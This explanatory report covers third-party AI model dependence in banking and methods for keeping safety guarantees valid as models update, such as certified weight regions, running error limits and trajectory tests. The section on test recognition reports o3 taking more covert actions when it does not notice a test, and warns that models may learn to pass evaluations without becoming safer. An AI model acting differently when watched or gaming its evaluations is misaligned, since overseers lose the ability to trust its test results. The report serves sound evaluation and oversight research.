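### When many deployers depend on one model

A supplier's mistake can affect all its customers at once. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three banks, and each bank's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the banks use different models that make independent mistakes, about 10 people are rejected by all three. If the banks use the same model and give it the same information, 1,000 people are rejected by all three. Each bank would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases, so no bank would discover the problem by testing its own model.

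Using different suppliers helps less than the example suggests, because their models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

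Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. A deployer that uses one company's model to check another's should still expect the two to share some mistakes.

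Shared dependence can also cause companies to have problems at the same time. If 100 companies use a model alias and the supplier points it to a new version on Tuesday, any regression reaches all of them that day. They may then all look for a replacement in the same week, from a few suppliers that might not have the capacity to serve them.

In SR 26-2, the agencies advise banks to consider their models together as well as individually, including any reliance on common data or methods. A bank can do this for its own models, but it cannot easily find out what its competitors use. Supervisors are better placed to find out, and by June 2026 they were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*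 that regulators are increasing their efforts to contain the risks. If supervisors recorded the supplier and version behind each important system, they could see how many banks a bad update would affect.

### What a small buyer can get into a contract

A deployer that will have to answer for a model may be unable to negotiate a contract that gives it advance notice of changes, a right to audit or a workable way to leave. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contractual protections from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. The OCC has also noted, in a request for public comments, that consolidation among suppliers can reduce community banks' negotiating power.

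These terms can help a bank avoid a loss, which is worth more than compensation afterwards. According to American Banker's opinion piece, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the invented bank paid $200,000 a year for its model and lost $5 million through a bad update, it could recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss.

Notice of changes is the most realistic demand, because a supplier can easily send the same message to every customer. A bank that takes six weeks to validate a model needs more than six weeks' notice, and the old version has to keep running in the meantime. The contract should define a change to include new system prompts, filters and routing rules as well as new weights. A supplier will reasonably want an exception for urgent security fixes, and could agree to report those on the day it makes them.

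Audit rights are harder to get and to use. A supplier with 10,000 customers cannot host an inspection for each of them, and a small bank may have nobody who can interpret the training records. One auditor could inspect the supplier on behalf of many customers, although a general audit would not test the model on each bank's own applicants. The Consumer Bankers Association recommends shared standards and certification for this reason, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association wants regulators to examine more suppliers directly. A small buyer may get more from permission to run its own tests at a reasonable price and share the results with other customers, which does the supplier little harm unless the results are bad.

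A right to cancel protects a buyer only if the buyer has an alternative. The contract can let the bank cancel without penalty when a new version fails an agreed test, and can require the supplier to keep the old version available during the move. The bank also has to keep its own test data and records, and try out a replacement before it needs one. Even a very small buyer can do much of this, because it requires no concession from the supplier. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the replacement may share the first model's faults, so for important decisions the bank should also be able to return to human review for a few weeks.

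Regulators can change the balance of power between buyers and suppliers by deciding what a buyer may accept. The Consumer Bankers Association asks them not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that is "not commercially available". This would be fair to a bank that has no alternative supplier, but it would also reward suppliers for withholding information, because their customers would not have to ask again. The order against Rite Aid took the opposite approach, under which a company that cannot get the information may not use the system. If every buyer in a market were under that rule, a supplier would have to disclose more or lose its customers, but a single small buyer would probably have to do without the product.

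Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) says that bank regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their suppliers, but that the OCC's request suggests the agency may be interested in regulating more of the suppliers' services directly. Direct supervision would suit checking facts that are the same for every bank, such as how the supplier trained the model and when the model last changed, but each bank would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

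## Proposals for keeping a guarantee valid while a model changes

A bank that needs six weeks to validate a model cannot keep up with a supplier that updates it every day, even if the contract guarantees notice of every change. Unless the bank insists on a frozen model, it needs a way to keep test results valid after the model changes. Researchers have proposed several methods since 2025, but most are at an early stage and some have no experiments behind them.

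### Is a frozen model safer?

In the conference paper *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue against freezing systems that still receive a reward signal in use and face a task too complicated to learn perfectly beforehand. The conditions around such a system keep changing. Its own actions change them, as when a recommender alters what people like, and so do outside events. Owners also revise their goals, and situations arise that training never included. A checkers program can stay fixed because researchers have solved the game.

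Their examples include the ride-sharing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced an algorithm that keeps learning from the results of its own matches between drivers and riders. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next. Before the full launch, Lyft tested the algorithm by alternating between policies in live service. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, but Lyft's team still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

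Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They are responding to the objection that engineers can test a fixed model thoroughly and list its failures before release.

There is good evidence that fixed models decay, including the UK heart-surgery models that lost accuracy over seven years. Models need not update themselves to address this. The invented bank can freeze version 3.1, watch its results and replace it with a tested version 3.2. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, and object mainly to people deciding when and how it happens. They make a reasonable case that this human control reduces performance, but give much less evidence that it reduces safety.

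Their argument also requires a reward signal that engineers can trust. They count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. But OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also came from real users, and they helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. A signal that works well enough for matching drivers with riders may be a poor guide for training a chatbot.

The case for freezing also rests on a weak premise, since nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. Freezing also preserves only some results. A frozen model that refuses a particular request for malware will still refuse it next year under the same settings, because the result depends on the weights, the prompt and the settings. But a frozen model that catches 72% of defaulters may catch a different share next year, because that result also depends on the borrowers. Freezing therefore makes more sense for a refusal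 policy than for a forecast about a changing population.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay about language-model agents, describes a possible compromise in which a company could let a model keep learning internally and release frozen snapshots only as fast as it can test them. For now, companies also have a technical reason to freeze language models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, explain that learning new tasks often makes a model worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, safety may become the main reason to freeze models.

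### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate in advance how far a model's weights can move without breaking a chosen requirement. Let *φ* be a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A region *T* around the current weights is safe at level *δ* if

E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ* for every *θ*′ in *T*

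where the average is over the population that the old test data came from. Engineers can then train the model in any way they like. If the new weights fall outside *T*, they move them to the nearest point inside it, a step called projection.

Suppose a loan model has two weights. It gives each applicant the score *w*₁ × debt + *w*₂ × missed payments and flags anyone who scores 10 or more. Currently, *w*₁ is 2 and *w*₂ is 3. The bank requires every update to classify three past applicants correctly, and its engineers consider a box in which *w*₁ runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and *w*₂ from 2.5 to 3.5.

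| Applicant | Debt | Missed payments | Score now | Worst score in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, defaulted | 4 | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| B, defaulted | 1 | 4 | 14 | 11.5 |
| C, repaid | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |

For A and B, the worst case is the lowest score, which occurs when both weights are at the bottom of their ranges. For C, the worst case is the highest score. All three worst-case scores are on the correct side of 10, so these three calculations show that every model in the box gets A, B and C right.

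Suppose retraining produces weights of 4 and 2.7. That model would give C, a good borrower, a score of 10.7 and wrongly flag them. The engineers reduce the first weight to 2.5, which lowers C's score to 7.7. They would also have to adjust weights of 2.9 and 2.7, even though a model with those weights classifies all three applicants correctly. To block fewer harmless updates, the method searches for the largest box it can certify.

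For a neural network, the software calculates a range of possible outputs for each layer and passes it to the next. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. But the calculation combines worst cases that could never occur together, so the ranges become too wide in deep networks. The box may then allow almost no change to the early layers.

If a model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own region, and the weights must stay where all the regions overlap. The original region is always one of them, which prevents bio-creep on the certified measure. But the overlap can only shrink, so the model may eventually have no room to learn anything new. The guarantee holds for any training data, including poisoned data, although a backdoor could still fit inside the region if its trigger never appears in the test data.

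The experiments used small models or changed only a small part of a larger one. In one, a network with two convolutional layers and a final classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. Its average accuracy was competitive with established methods that offer no guarantee. In another, the researchers retrained only the final classifier of ResNet18, an image model. They also trained a single layer to detect hate speech from the outputs of frozen language models. They certified useful minimum accuracies on the original hate-speech data, though this sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data.

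The digit experiments also show how restrictive a region can be. In one test, a basic certified region left the network with only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% on average when the researchers used examples of the second pair to decide which weights needed to be free to change. However, a developer often won't have examples of what a model will need to learn next.

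The guarantee also has to allow for sampling error. With *N* test examples and a chance *β* of being wrong, the measured error must be below *δ* by at least

√(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*)

For the bank's 1,000 defaulters and 95% confidence, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee that an updated model catches 65% of defaulters, the bank would need even the worst model in the region to catch 68.9% of those in the test. Version 3.1 catches 72%, so the worst model can fall only about three points below it. The certificate also covers only the population the test loans came from, so it may no longer hold if the data drift.

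These experiments did not certify a useful region for all the weights of a large language model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, think formal proofs about such models are hard to scale and propose attaching the guarantee to simpler software around them. In a drone, for example, a monitor could check each movement the model proposes and hand control to a simple, verified program if the drone gets too close to a building. This guarantee can stay valid after retraining because it does not depend on the model's weights. But it needs a rule that software can check, such as a minimum distance, and nobody has an equally precise rule for good medical advice.

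### A running limit on the error rate

A deployer can also let the model change and keep measuring how often it is wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system that obtains the correct answers for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the recent error rate. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, the system passes cases to people instead of deciding them itself. It then schedules a return to an earlier checkpoint or a retraining.

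Repeated checks raise the chance of error. An ordinary 95% limit is wrong up to 5% of the time. If a bank calculated a new one each week from separate data, the chance of at least one wrong limit in a year could be as high as 93%. An anytime-valid limit has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, however often the bank checks and whenever it decides to stop collecting labels.

Drift2Act achieves this by dividing the 5% among all future checks. Check number *t* gets a share *δ*ₜ = 6*δ*/(π²*t*²), where *δ* is 5%. The shares add up to *δ* because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If the sample has *n* labels, the upper limit is

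*U*ₜ = observed error rate + √(ln(π²*n*² / 6*δ*ₜ) / 2*n*)

Suppose the threshold is 20%, as in the experiments. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the first check needs about 180 labels to bring the limit below 20%, and the hundredth needs about 310. If 10% of the sampled answers are wrong, the first check needs nearly 880.

The researchers tested the method on three streams of images: tissue slides from different hospitals, pictures in different styles such as sketches and clip art, and a set of photographs with artificial drift. Labels arrived 50 time steps late. In the table, a violation is a time step when the error rate exceeded 20%, and cost is in the researchers' own units.

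| Response to drift | Violations, tissue | Violations, styles | Violations, artificial | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 | 2.6–4.1 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 | 36–45 |
| Adapt constantly | 3 | 6 | 4 | 52–64 |
| Drift2Act without the error limit | 7 | 11 | 8 | 16.8–22.5 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21.2–29.8 |

The alarm-only system's poor results are unsurprising because it did nothing after an alarm. It is fairer to compare Drift2Act with a version that lacks its error limit. In that comparison, the limit removed nearly all the violations but raised the cost by about a third. The violations counted only decisions a system made itself, so passing hard cases to people improved its score but gave them more work.

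The researchers set the cost of each label at 0.05 units, so 880 labels would cost 44, more than Drift2Act spent on any whole stream. Drift2Act probably certified the model only when its error rate was below 10%.

The guarantee depends on random sampling, so a deployer cannot substitute complaints or thumbs-up ratings, which come from users who choose to respond. It covers only average error, so a bank worried about self-employed borrowers would need a separate sample of them. Late labels are a bigger problem, because the limit describes the most recent labeled cases. A sudden fault can go unmeasured until labels for the affected cases arrive, which might take a day for a model that sorts documents but up to a year for one that predicts loan defaults.

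### Testing how a system changes

Some systems adapt separately to each user, so nobody can test every resulting version. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying these systems' trajectories, meaning how their capabilities and habits change with experience. Evaluators would first identify the behaviours a system can develop and estimate how likely each one is. After release, they would try to forecast how a particular copy will change.

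The mapping takes place in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of the system are run through long simulated histories. For example, a tester might run 1,000 copies of Barez's imagined coding assistant through six months of interactions with simulated users, some of whom argue whenever the assistant refuses a request. At regular intervals, the tester pauses learning, runs the same safety tests on each copy and records the results. The tester then uses these records to train a monitor that predicts a copy's later behaviour from its present state and its next interactions. The monitor should also report the uncertainty of its predictions. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that predicts how a chatbot's behaviour changes within one conversation, but their own paper is a proposal without experiments.

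They also explain that the forecast might fail because the system could be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled every ten conversations, a difference of one part in a million would become complete after about 200 conversations. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 conversations.

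A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. All 1,000 simulated copies might settle into a harmless one while a rare sequence of requests leads to a dangerous one. If none of the 1,000 goes wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 bad cases among a million users. This bound holds only if real users resemble the simulated ones, but an attacker would search for the rare sequence.

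Realistic histories are hard to build. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that testers could create a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce months of connected causes and effects. Testing copies of models taken from live use would avoid this problem but would be expensive.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems whose changes are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that makes differences shrink over time, as in the earlier example, where retraining halved the hospital model's distance from its stable prediction. Another is to limit how much experience a system can accumulate, or to pause its learning when forecasts become unreliable. They acknowledge that developers could ignore these recommendations. Nobody yet knows how serious chaos or multiple attractors are in real systems. Memory features already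 in use would be a sensible place to study this.

### Distance limits, logs and internal checks

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez suggests simpler rules, including a limit on how much a model may change from the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would trigger a new evaluation. Choosing what to measure is difficult, because the distance between two versions' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave.

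Training can change a model's behaviour much more than random noise of the same size, because it tends to move weights in a coordinated direction. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, all equal to 1, by its own weight, and refuses a request if the total is above a threshold. If training lowers every weight by 0.001, the total falls by 10, which could turn many refusals into answers. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the total typically changes by only about 0.1, even though the new model is just as far from the original.

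Real models show similar effects. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave more broadly.

A limit on how much a model's answers may change is more useful, and a tester can measure the change by repeating saved prompts. But improvements also change the answers, so a strict limit would block useful updates. The limit is better used to decide when to test again than to prove that a model is safe.

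Barez also proposes logs of what a model learned during use, which could help investigators work out after an incident whether the original training or later learning caused the harm. The logs would be more useful with saved checkpoints. If a fault persists once it appears, investigators can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeat. Eleven tests would be enough for the 1,752 checkpoints that a five-hour cycle could produce in a year. This search requires saved copies, but Behdin and colleagues advise engineers to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts".

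Reading the log itself would be much harder because one Cursor cycle can draw on billions of tokens. The task would be easier for systems that store what they learn as text.

If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update. Barez argues that this could be quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before the model's answers change. But existing methods mostly describe fixed models, and a feature could survive while the rest of the model stopped responding to it. Barez also suggests putting safety behaviour in a separate part of the model that does not learn, but today's models have no such division. Barez acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

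### When a model recognises a test

Repeated tests are useful only if the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before acting. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from that reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

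This can make comparisons between versions misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If version 1 recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 17%. If version 2 recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 8%, although users still experience misbehaviour 20% of the time.

Frequent testing could itself change the model. Barez warns that if a model learns from all its conversations, the evaluations become part of its training, and the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer. A provider can exclude test conversations from the training data, but it has to identify all of them, including those from outside auditors.

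Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, internal activity showed unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put its recognition into words at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to internal activity and to tools equivalent to any the developer has for suppressing test recognition. Apollo has an interest in such access because it evaluates models for the leading developers, but the o3 experiment did require the ability to edit the model's reasoning.

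Developers also adapt to tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the competitive pressures that shape AI companies' products also lead the companies to learn what evaluators look for. A random sample of real cases, as in Drift2Act, is harder to game because the model answers before anyone decides which answers to check.

### What a customer can use

Many of these methods require the supplier's help.

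| Method | Access it needs | Use with another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Certified region | Weights and control of training | Only for a part that the deployer trains itself |
| Monitor with a verified fallback | The model's proposed actions | Yes, if software can check the rule |
| Running error limit | Answers and prompt, correct labels | Yes, though retraining needs the supplier |
| Trajectory tests | Copies that testers can pause and reset | Partly, for memory that the deployer controls |
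| Limit on changes in answers | Repeated queries | Yes |
| Update logs | The supplier's records and checkpoints | Only if the contract provides them |
| Internal checks | Weights and internal activity | Only with open weights or special access |

The hate-speech experiment shows how a deployer could certify its own part of a system. The deployer can rent a language model that converts text into numbers, then train and certify a small classifier on those numbers. The certificate would become void if the supplier changed the language model, so the deployer would still need a version that stays the same.

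Suppose a bank rents a model to sort customers' letters. Staff can check a random sample each day and take over the sorting when the estimated upper limit on the error rate gets too high. The bank can also rerun saved prompts to detect a change in the model before staff have labeled enough letters to reveal it.
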